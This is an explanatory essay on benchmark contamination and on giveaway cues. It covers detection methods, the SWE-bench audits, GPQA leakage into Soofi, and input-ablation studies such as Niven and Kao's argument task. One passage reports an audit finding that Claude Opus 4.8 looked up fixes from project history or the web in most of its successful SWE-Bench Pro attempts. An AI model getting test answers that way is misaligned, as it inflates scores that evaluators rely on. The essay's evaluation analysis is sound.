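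Contamination takes several forms. *Excess Separability* (2026) lists word-for-word copies of a test item, paraphrases, the document the item came from, and later discussions of the benchmark. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) adds that developers train some models on text generated by other models, and that this text can closely resemble benchmark items.

The main checks need different kinds of access and miss different kinds of contamination.

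| Check | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Search for shared word sequences | The training data | Paraphrases and translations |
| Ask the model to complete test items | The model's answers | Anything the model can't recite |
| Compare original and shuffled item order | The model's probabilities, and a test file in random order | Files seen only once, single items, paraphrases |
| Compare scores before and after a date | Known dates for tests and training data | Contamination too small to stand out from changes in difficulty or skill |

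### Searching the training data

OpenAI searched GPT-3's training data for runs of 13 words that also appeared in a benchmark, and GPT-4's for runs of 50 characters. Such searches can raise false alarms. SQuAD, a reading test, takes its passages from Wikipedia, so a search finds them in nearly any training collection, even one that doesn't contain the questions.

Paraphrased test items that filters miss are a bigger problem. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3 for items with the same content as a test item but different wording. They retrieved the training texts closest in meaning to each test item, then had another language model judge whether solving one would be enough to solve the other. They found a match for 76% of the problems in CodeForces,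 a set of programming-contest problems, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the matching pairs.

The figure for MBPP is less serious than it sounds. One of its exercises is to flatten a nested list, which many programming tutorials cover, so a match may not have come from the benchmark. But the researchers also found that one of Olmo 3's training sets contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles. A simple search would have caught those copies. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

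### Testing the model itself

Most developers of leading models keep their training data secret, so outsiders have to test the model itself. They can give it the start of a test item and see whether it continues word for word. A long, exact continuation is strong evidence that the model saw the item in training, but a short one may be a good guess. A model can also benefit from having seen an item without being able to recite it.

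Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, proposed a test with a known rate of false alarms. If the organisers shuffled their items before publishing them, a model that has never seen the file has no reason to find the published order more likely than any other. The test works as follows:

1. Divide the file into about 50 blocks of consecutive items.
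2. Calculate the probability that the model gives to each block in its published order.
3. Shuffle the items within each block about 50 times and average the logarithms of the resulting probabilities.
4. Test whether the published order does better on average across the blocks.

For block $i$, the quantity to average is

$$s_i=\log p(\text{published order})-\operatorname{mean}\bigl[\log p(\text{shuffled order})\bigr]$$

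To see how sensitive the test is, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text and ten test sets of about 500 to 1,500 items. The test detected all seven sets inserted at least ten times, with p-values below one in ten billion, but missed all three inserted once. In a follow-up, it became reliable at around four copies.

They then applied it to public models and found little evidence of contamination. The lowest p-value, 0.001 for Mistral-7B on a set of school science questions, was borderline after nearly 40 comparisons. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) used the same test on multilingual benchmarks and flagged the instruction-tuned 7B versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral. A file that lists similar items together could cause such a result without contamination, because any good model would assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one. But the base version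 of Gemma passed, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

### Before and after a date

If a benchmark gives dates for its items, a researcher can compare a model's scores on items from before and after its training cutoff. A sharp drop on the later items suggests contamination, unless those items are harder. A researcher can also compare models from before and after the benchmark's publication. But newer models tend to be more capable as well as more likely to have seen the items, so either could explain a higher score.

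Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tried to separate the effect of exposure from ability statistically. In a collection of 12 models and 11 benchmarks, nine benchmarks had no model old enough for a clean comparison. In a larger collection of 69 models, the clean group was only a few old, weak ones, and the estimated effect of exposure on GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems, was positive or negative depending on how they weighted the items. They got a stable result only with a benchmark from the middle of the period, which had models of similar ability from before and after its release.

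### How often the detectors are right

Newer methods rely on subtler differences in a model's confidence. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three of these methods on 25 models and reported correct verdicts in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%.

In one experiment, Zarzecki and colleagues tested each method on 32 cases of 2,000 documents, about the size of a benchmark. Half of the cases used text from the models' training data, and half used held-out text from the same sources. LLM Dataset Inference, which compares the suspect items with similar ones that the model has certainly not seen, was right in 28 cases. A variant that generates its own comparison items was right in 12. CoDeC, which checks whether examples from the same dataset make the model more confident, flagged all 32, so it was right in 16. Even the best method raised false alarms when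 the comparison items differed in kind from the suspect ones, as a benchmark's training and test items often do. The researchers conclude that a record of what went into the training data is better evidence than any of these statistics.

Contamination is even harder to detect in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) evaluated ten detectors. Several detected contamination at first, but further training weakened the evidence. When an already advanced reasoning model had trained on the test items, most detectors did about as well as guessing.

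Even a check designed to expose memorisation can fail on paraphrased test items. Xiao and Cheng compared models' accuracy on original and paraphrased test items, then subtracted the same difference for an uncontaminated model. They used saved results from models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated, so they already knew which models were contaminated.

| What the model had trained on | Models | Advantage on original wording (points) | Flagged |
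|---|---|---|---|
| Official training items only | 2 | −1.2 | 0% |
| Test items, one pass | 8 | 6.2 | 62% |
| Test items, standard training | 8 | 18.7 | 75% |
| Paraphrased test items | 8 | −9.1 | 0% |

The check missed every model that had trained on paraphrases, because those models did better on the paraphrased wording. Comparing the paraphrases with newly written items identified these models, which scored an average of 33 points higher on the paraphrases. There were no false alarms, but this is weak evidence because only two models served as controls.

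Accuracy can also drop on paraphrases because they are harder than the original questions. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a text, models that had not seen the test did about 21 points worse on the paraphrases for this reason. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) also found many cases where a model got the original question wrong and a paraphrase right, which memorising the original would not explain.

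### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench gives a model a bug report from an open-source Python project and the project's code from before the repair. The model has to write a fix, which hidden tests then check. For SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, software engineers reviewed 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500. SWE-bench Verified became a standard measure of programming skill. By February 2026, the best score had reached 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier.

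OpenAI then stopped using SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Some hidden tests checked for details that were not in the bug report. In one task, the tests loaded a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair that used any other name would fail.

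Faulty tasks can expose contamination, because a model trained on the original fix can meet test requirements that the task description leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django, the software being fixed, had added this parameter around version 4.1. This is good evidence that the model had been trained on later material about Django, though perhaps only the public release notes.

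OpenAI also tested directly for memorised tasks. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the official repair, and let it question another model for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. A judge model rated how much task-specific information the questioned model revealed. When contamination looked strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away.

All three models under test reproduced parts of some tasks:

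- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identifier and returned details of its description and repair, down to the line numbers.
- Claude Opus 4.5 received an identifier and a short description of the change. It named the right file and function and quoted a programmer's comment word for word.
- GPT-5.2 received an identifier and part of a bug report and returned the exact repair.

The GPT-5.2 example is the weakest because the report said that a function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing, which nearly determines the fix. But the model also added the same check for a missing password, as the original programmer had. The comment that Claude quoted would be much harder to guess.

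These examples show that the three models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI published no count, so we can't tell how much of the 80.9% depended on that exposure. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make a company's rivals look better. Whatever the motive, the findings are more credible because OpenAI published evidence against its own model.

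### Passing tasks that are broken

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI's tests had found fewer and milder signs of contamination there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix from memory. On the 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

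An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents examined them under a researcher's supervision and classed 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also separately reviewed each flagged task, and 249 were classed as broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so some of those may be broken too.

A model that scores 80.3% has passed 587 tasks, more than the number of sound ones. If $S$ is the score and $b$ the share of broken tasks, the model must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least

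$$S-(1-b)$$

of the benchmark. This is the most favourable case, in which it passed every sound task. The table applies the formula to both reviews.

| | Agent review | Engineers' review |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Other tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Broken tasks passed, at least | 56 | 105 |
| The same, without tasks whose tests were too lax | 26 | 36 |

The model could have passed some of the broken tasks without remembering the answers, because their tests checked too little and could accept an incomplete repair. The agents found this fault in about 30 tasks, while the engineers chose it as the main fault in about 69. The last row of the table shows that some passes remain even if the model passed all of those. But the engineers often found several faults in one task, so lax tests may also explain some of the remaining passes.

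A model can also guess a hidden requirement. If every similar function in a project has a name starting with "get_", a new one probably should too, and a good programmer would notice. An overly strict test rejects only some of the correct repairs, whereas a correct answer always loses the point when the reference label is wrong, as in the smoking data.

Models may also have memorised the repairs. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both attached notes about memorisation to their own SWE-Bench Pro scores in 2026. Ganhotra also objects that OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task. With those verdicts, anyone could compare a model's pass rates on sound and broken tasks and check whether it passes the overly strict ones more often than it could by guessing.

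Some models could look up the fix instead of remembering it. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, reports an audit by Cursor, which makes a programming tool, that found Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix from the project's history or the web in 63% of its successful attempts. When Cursor blocked access to both, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The attempts with retrieved fixes made up about 55 points of the original score, but the model lost only 14, so it could apparently have solved about three quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix. The audit is still a good reason to distrust the 87.1%, but the fault was in how people ran the test, so searching the training data would not reveal it.

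A score above the share of sound tasks is therefore a reason to examine the model's passes on broken tasks, but it doesn't show how the model got them. A score below that share doesn't rule out that the model has seen the answers. OpenAI found faults in about 82 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so at most 83.6% are sound. The best score was still below that when OpenAI found GPT-5.2 passing tasks it should have failed.

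### Paraphrased questions from GPQA Diamond

Soofi S is a German and English language model from a consortium of German research institutes and companies. Its developers disclosed in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) that its training data contained paraphrased questions from GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. Some of them came from GPQA Diamond, the benchmark's hard subset. The paraphrases were in English and machine-translated German.

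The developers had built a dataset called QA-base from paraphrased training questions for 25 benchmarks. GPQA has no training questions, but Hugging Face labels its only file "train" by default, and the developers' program selected files by label, so it included GPQA's test questions. People outside the project noticed the mistake when they read the published dataset. A wider audit then found the same problem with three more benchmarks, none of which the developers had used for their own results.

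The developers had tracked the model's scores during training and saw nothing unusual. Its GPQA Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4% in the phase that included the leaked questions. In that phase, its scores also rose by 18.3 points on the programming benchmark HumanEval and by 9.0 points on the science part of MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Droste and colleagues don't report a comparison run without the leaked questions, so the size of the inflation is unknown. They withdrew the GPQA scores and recalculated the averages without them for every model in their comparison.

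They now check each dataset against a list of permitted files and search the final training data for word sequences from their tests. The list would have prevented this mistake, but the search might well have missed it, as it missed most of the paraphrases in Olmo 3's data.

The model got more than half of GPQA Diamond wrong even though its training data included rephrased test questions. The GPQA questions were only part of QA-base, which made up about 0.05% of the data in that phase. Contamination can therefore occur without producing a near-perfect score.

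### Do private tests reach their ceiling as fast?

If contamination were the main reason for high scores, private benchmarks, whose questions are hidden, should be less prone to them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, ICML 2026) examined 60 benchmarks and found no meaningful difference between private and public ones. It classed 29 of the 60 as highly saturated, meaning that the top models' scores were too close to tell apart. This looks like evidence that something other than leaked questions pushes scores close to the maximum.

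The comparison can't support that conclusion because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few for a simple comparison of saturated and unsaturated benchmarks to show that privacy helps. With 29 of the 60 benchmarks saturated, chance alone would leave all four private ones unsaturated about 6.5% of the time. Even that result, the best possible for private tests, would miss the usual 5% threshold.

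The study also doesn't measure speed. Its index describes one snapshot of the leaderboard:

$$S=\exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{SE}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_5$ are the best and fifth-best scores, and $SE$ is the standard error of their difference. A value near 1 means the top five scores are too close to separate. This could happen at 40% as well as at 99%, so a saturated benchmark need not have near-perfect scores.

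The index depends heavily on how one counts test items. To keep huge benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of items, so 1,000 items count as about 32. If the top score on a 1,000-item test is 90% and the fifth is 86%, the index is 0.79, which they class as high. With the real number of items, it would be about 0.0005, or very low. When they recalculated the index using the real numbers, the benchmarks' order stayed similar, but only 18% of the benchmarks remained in the same category.

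Akhtar and colleagues found that age and test size predicted saturation most consistently, with older and smaller benchmarks more saturated. Contamination could explain the link with age, but so could years of real progress, and the researchers say their analysis doesn't identify the cause.

Private tests may also be an unreliable comparison, because leaked public items from the same benchmark can raise scores on the private ones. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on copies or paraphrases of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the unseen half. When they mixed paraphrases into other training data at a rate of four in 10,000, their estimate of the natural rate, accuracy on unseen items still rose by 10 or 11 points. Scores on a newly written set in the same style, such as GSM1k, could be inflated in the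 same way.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the score is supposed to measure. The purpose of a shared task is to get better at unseen items in the same format. The score becomes misleading when people treat it as a measure of general reasoning. Spiesberger and colleagues found that the gains mostly did not carry over to related benchmarks, but for MuSR they used a set of detective puzzles on which Olmo 3 scored 28%, close to guessing. A test that hard for the model might not have shown a moderate improvement in reasoning.

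## Does the score hold when the input is changed or partly removed?

Even a new test set with no leaked answers can contain cues that give away the label, such as the word "not" that crowdworkers added when writing contradictions. Researchers can find these cues by editing the test items.

One kind of edit removes information that the task requires. For example, if the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the researcher deletes one of the two sentences. Any score above guessing must then come from cues in the remaining sentence. The researcher usually retrains the system on the shortened items so that it can learn those cues. Another kind of edit changes an item so that the right answer either stays the same or changes in a known way. The researcher then checks whether the system answers the edited item correctly. This needs no retraining, so it also works on models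 that outsiders can only query.

Reading the seven hand-written rules from the smoking challenge is enough to show that they would fail if the input were changed. The last rule labels a patient a past smoker if a clause contains "tobacco" and no earlier rule applies. "She used tobacco daily" and "she uses tobacco daily" therefore both produce "past smoker", though the second describes a current smoker. "Her husband continues to smoke" produces "current smoker", though it gives no information about the patient's own habits. The rules scored 1.0 on "unknown" because none of the 63 test records in that category contained a sentence like this.

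It helps to score the original and the edited item as a pair, which counts as right only if both answers are right. Suppose there are two possible answers and the edit reverses the right one. A system that ignores the edited part gives the same answer both times, so it gets 50% of the items right but none of the pairs. Random guessing also gets 50% of the items right on average, but 25% of the pairs.

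### An argument task without the argument

The best-known failure comes from SemEval, an annual series of shared tasks in language processing. In a 2018 task, a system read a claim, a reason for it and two possible warrants (unstated assumptions that link the reason to the claim), then had to pick the one that makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do, which would support the opposite claim.

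Guessing gives a score of 50%, and only one system in the contest scored above 60%. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) later trained BERT on the same data. Its best run reached 77%, while people with no training in the task averaged 80%. The result surprised them because the items require knowledge of the world, such as what a monopoly is, and BERT had only 1,210 training items to learn from. They retrained it on incomplete items to see where the score came from.

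| What BERT saw | Best run | Median run |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 77.0% | 71.2% |
| Reason and warrants | 75.0% | 57.4% |
| Claim and warrants | 73.2% | 50.3% |
| Warrants only | 71.2% | 67.5% |

BERT could still pick the right warrant 71% of the time when the whole argument was removed. Niven and Kao add the four points gained from the reason and the two gained from the claim, for a total of 77%, and conclude that cues explain the entire score. But this sum works only for the best runs. In the median run, adding the reason or the claim made BERT worse, though some of the runs on partial items may have failed to train, as five of the 20 runs on complete items did. Still, because BERT can reach 71% without seeing an argument, a score in the seventies on this test set is no evidence of understanding arguments.

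The strongest single cue was the word "not". To measure such a cue, Niven and Kao calculate its coverage $\xi$, the share of items in which only one of the two warrants contains it, and its productivity $\pi$, the share of those items in which that warrant is the right one. A system that follows the cue where it can and guesses elsewhere has an expected accuracy of

$$\xi\,\pi+\frac{1-\xi}{2}$$

In the training data, "not" has a coverage of 0.66 and a productivity of 0.65, which gives an accuracy of 60%. In the test data, its coverage is 0.77 and its productivity 0.52, which gives 52%. The most obvious cue therefore explains almost none of BERT's test score. BERT must have combined many weaker cues, and Niven and Kao found that it relied on "not" less than simpler models did. A researcher who searched only the test set for suspicious words could easily have missed the problem.

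A weak system can also miss cues that are in the data. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the dataset, reports that a simple language model scored close to chance on the test set. Its neural networks also did no better than chance after the researchers added a reversed version of each argument to the training data. They took this as a sign that words and phrases alone can't solve the task. Two years later, a stronger model got most of its score from words and phrases. A low score on incomplete items therefore rules out only the cues that the tested system could find.

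### The same arguments with the claims reversed

A high score on incomplete items shows that a dataset contains cues, but a system that sees the complete items might still reason properly. To test this, Niven and Kao added a second version of every argument, in which they negated the claim, kept the reason and swapped the right and wrong warrants. For example, when the claim becomes that Google is a harmful monopoly and the reason is still that people can choose not to use it, the right warrant becomes that all other search engines redirect to Google. Every cue in the warrants now points to the right answer in one version and the wrong answer in the other, so a system that ignores the claim scores 50%.

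After training on the original arguments, BERT scored 53% on this balanced test in its best run and 50.5% in its median run. We would expect this drop to chance if BERT relied on cues in the warrants. A system that gets 77% of the original items right by looking only at the warrants will get 23% of their mirror images right, for an average of 50%.

The edit seems fair. Most of the negated claims already occurred elsewhere in the dataset, and a native speaker wrote the rest, so the mirrored arguments are in ordinary English. But Niven and Kao's conclusion that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension" applies to BERT as trained on this dataset. The cues let BERT score well without using the claim, so training did little to teach it to use the claim. When they included mirrored arguments in the training data, BERT did beat chance, though they attribute this to further cues that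 connect particular claims with particular warrants. Balancing a dataset to remove some cues can leave others in place.

### A deliberately flawed method

Researchers can also leave the items alone and weaken the method. Bevendorff, Hagen and colleagues (2019) did this in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation in the Evaluation of Authorship Verification*. Authorship verification is the task of deciding whether the same person wrote two texts, and PAN, a long-running series of text forensics competitions, had organised several shared tasks on it. Bevendorff and colleagues built a deliberately flawed verifier that still scored well. They traced the biases that made this possible, concluded that the design of the experiments "cannot guarantee pushing forward the state of the art", and compiled a refined collection of texts as a remedy.

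The flawed verifier, like BERT run without the argument, is a baseline that a sound system has to beat. Its score doesn't prove that the competition's leading systems had the same flaws, but if they scored no higher, their scores are no evidence that they were better.

In authorship verification, a system can do well by comparing topics instead of style if texts by the same author are usually about the same subject and texts by different authors usually aren't. *POSNoise* (2020) describes a way to mask the words that carry the topic, so that a system has to rely on style. With six verification methods on seven collections of texts, it led to better results than a well-known masking technique in 34 of 42 comparisons, with accuracy gains of up to 10%. A score on masked text therefore depends on the mask as well as the system, so testing with only one masking technique can be misleading.

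PAN has since chosen texts that make such shortcuts less useful. *Overview of the Authorship Verification Task at PAN 2022* (Stamatatos, Kestemont and colleagues, 2022) reports that the 2020 and 2021 tasks both used fan fiction, but the 2021 task switched from a closed set of authors to an open one, with test authors the systems had not seen. The 2022 task compared texts of different kinds.

### Names replaced with placeholders

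Scores mostly held up under a test of this sort in a shared task on telling similar languages apart. Systems read short newspaper excerpts and had to distinguish, for example, Czech from Slovak or Brazilian from European Portuguese. In the 2014 edition, two teams trained on additional texts and did worse as a result. The organisers suspected that names were the reason. A text full of Brazilian politicians and companies is probably in Brazilian Portuguese, but a system that relies on such names may do badly when it is trained on one collection of news and tested on another.

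For the next edition, Zampieri, Tan and colleagues therefore prepared two test sets of 14,000 excerpts, with 1,000 from each of 14 categories (*Overview of the DSL Shared Task 2015*). They left one set unchanged and replaced all the names in the other with a placeholder. Seven teams that trained only on the official data submitted results for both.

| Team | Original text | Names hidden | Fall in points |
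|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | 95.54% | 94.01% | 1.53 |
| MMS | 95.24% | 92.78% | 2.46 |
| NRC | 95.24% | 93.01% | 2.23 |
| SUKI | 94.67% | 93.02% | 1.65 |
| BOBICEV | 94.14% | 92.22% | 1.92 |
| PRHLT | 92.74% | 90.80% | 1.94 |
| NLEL | 64.04% | 62.78% | 1.26 |

The two sets contain different excerpts, but they are so large that sampling error accounts for only about half a point of each difference. The winner made about a third more mistakes without the names but still got 94% right. Names therefore helped every system a little, but most of each score came from the language itself.

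One pair of categories did much worse than the averages. On the original text, the systems came close to 100% for three pairs: Bulgarian and Macedonian, Czech and Slovak, and Indonesian and Malay. With the names hidden, Indonesian and Malay became difficult to tell apart. These are only two of the 14 categories, so a loss of about 11 points in each, with no change elsewhere, would account for the winner's entire fall of 1.53 points. A near-perfect score in one category needs its own check because a large drop there may barely change the overall score.

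Zampieri and colleagues call the names "legitimate features", even though they wanted systems to learn about language. Whether a cue is legitimate depends on where people will use the system. Names are good evidence for sorting a news archive by country, because Indonesian papers will go on writing about Indonesian politicians. But they would mislead a system that had to identify the language of a Malaysian tourist's letters from Jakarta. The word "not" in the argument task has no such use, because its link with the right answer comes from how people wrote the dataset.

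Masking can also make a text unnatural. In one of the organisers' examples, a Spanish sentence about a film competing for a prize, 15 placeholders replace most of the content, but the English words "above all" remain, apparently left over from a title. A system could lose points on such a sentence because the sentence is unlike its training data, whether or not the system relied on names. Researchers could check this by hiding the same number of ordinary words in other excerpts and measuring how far the score falls. Only the drop beyond that would be due to the names.

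### Hospital records without the smoking words

In the smoking challenge, Wicentowski and Sydes dealt with this problem by asking people to do the edited task too. They removed the smoking terms by hand from the 146 training records that gave information about smoking, and trained a classifier on the remaining text. For example, one patient's clothes had caught fire while she was smoking in a hospital's smoking room. Deleting only "she was smoking" would have left the mention of the smoking room, so they removed the whole phrase and changed the tense of the main verb to keep the sentence grammatical.

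Three experts then judged a sample of 55 edited records. Two of them pointed out that one record still contained smoking terms, and Wicentowski and Sydes dropped it. Some of the 91 records outside the sample may well have had the same fault. The remaining 54 records came from 34 smokers and 20 non-smokers. The experts could answer "unknown" if they weren't sure, but the two versions of the classifier labelled every record. The last row of the table shows the result of calling every patient a smoker.

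| | Records labelled | Labelled correctly | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oncology nurse | 46 | 34 | 0.68 |
| Classifier, version 1 | 54 | 36 | 0.67 |
| Classifier, version 2 | 54 | 35 | 0.65 |
| Trial statistician | 40 | 29 | 0.62 |
| Oncology research fellow | 6 | 6 | 0.20 |
| "Smoker" every time | 54 | 34 | 0.63 |

Wicentowski and Sydes conclude that the classifier did about as well as the experts, and their F-scores were similar. But the classifier beat the fixed answer by only one or two records, and it did worse than the fixed answer on the official test. Both versions labelled 23 of the 41 edited test records correctly, while calling everyone a smoker would have been right for 25. The F-scores also penalize the research fellow for answering only six times, although all six answers were correct.

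Comparing the system with people helps show whether a low score after an edit means that the system has lost its shortcut or that nobody could do the edited task. Here the experts struggled too. The records contained little other evidence about smoking, so the seven rules must have got their good results from the explicit words, as the task intends.

A better result would not necessarily have revealed a fault in the classifier. Lung cancer is real evidence that a patient may have smoked, and a hospital looking for smokers whose records don't mention smoking would want a system to use it, but it is the wrong evidence for a system that is supposed to report what the doctor wrote.

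None of this would have been visible in the overall score. On the complete test set, the classifier's entries still scored 0.83 without the smoking words, because of the 63 easy "unknown" records. When researchers remove information from some items, they should score only those items.

### Easy questions, asked again with small changes

Today's leading models score so high on many tests that a single attempt no longer separates them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, combines changed inputs with repeated attempts. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, some of them with a picture. In one, the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with one original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying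 logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). On the strict measure, a model passes a family only if it gives 16 correct answers, four to each question.

The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. On the strict measure, they passed 80.5% to 92.4% of families, with an average of 85.8%, so the spread between them grew from two points to 12. The strict scores are also less precise because they rest on 136 families. For a model that passes 86% of them, the sampling error is about six points either way, so neighbouring places on the leaderboard may mean little.

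A fall from 97% to 86% might suggest that models slip at random, but the numbers don't fit that. If a model had the same chance $a$ of answering correctly every time, and its errors were independent, it would pass a share

$$a^{16}$$

of the families. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single tries, which would give 70%. It actually passed 92.4%. Its errors must be concentrated in about ten families, while it answered the rest correctly every time. This is better news for users than random slips would be, since they may be able to learn which kinds of question to avoid. Many of those are visual. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 79 of the 136 families include pictures, and that errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions and paths accounted for 31%, and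 miscounted objects for 23%.

A model can fail a family because a small change to the question made it answer wrongly, or because it gave different answers to exactly the same question. Only the first kind of failure bears on whether the model relied on giveaway cues or memorised items, but the family score doesn't separate the two. To tell them apart, one would have to compare the family score with the share of single questions that the model answers correctly four times in a row.

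The choice of questions also lowers the scores. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, in May or June 2026. Models are probably more reliable on everyday easy questions than on the easy questions selected this way.

It is also unclear whether people would pass. According to Faisal, at least three of four human raters answered each original question correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8% on one attempt, below the leading models' scores. If people's errors were independent, someone with that accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. The real figure is probably higher because people's errors are likely concentrated in certain questions too, but without knowing it, we can't say that the models' 86% falls short of human reliability.
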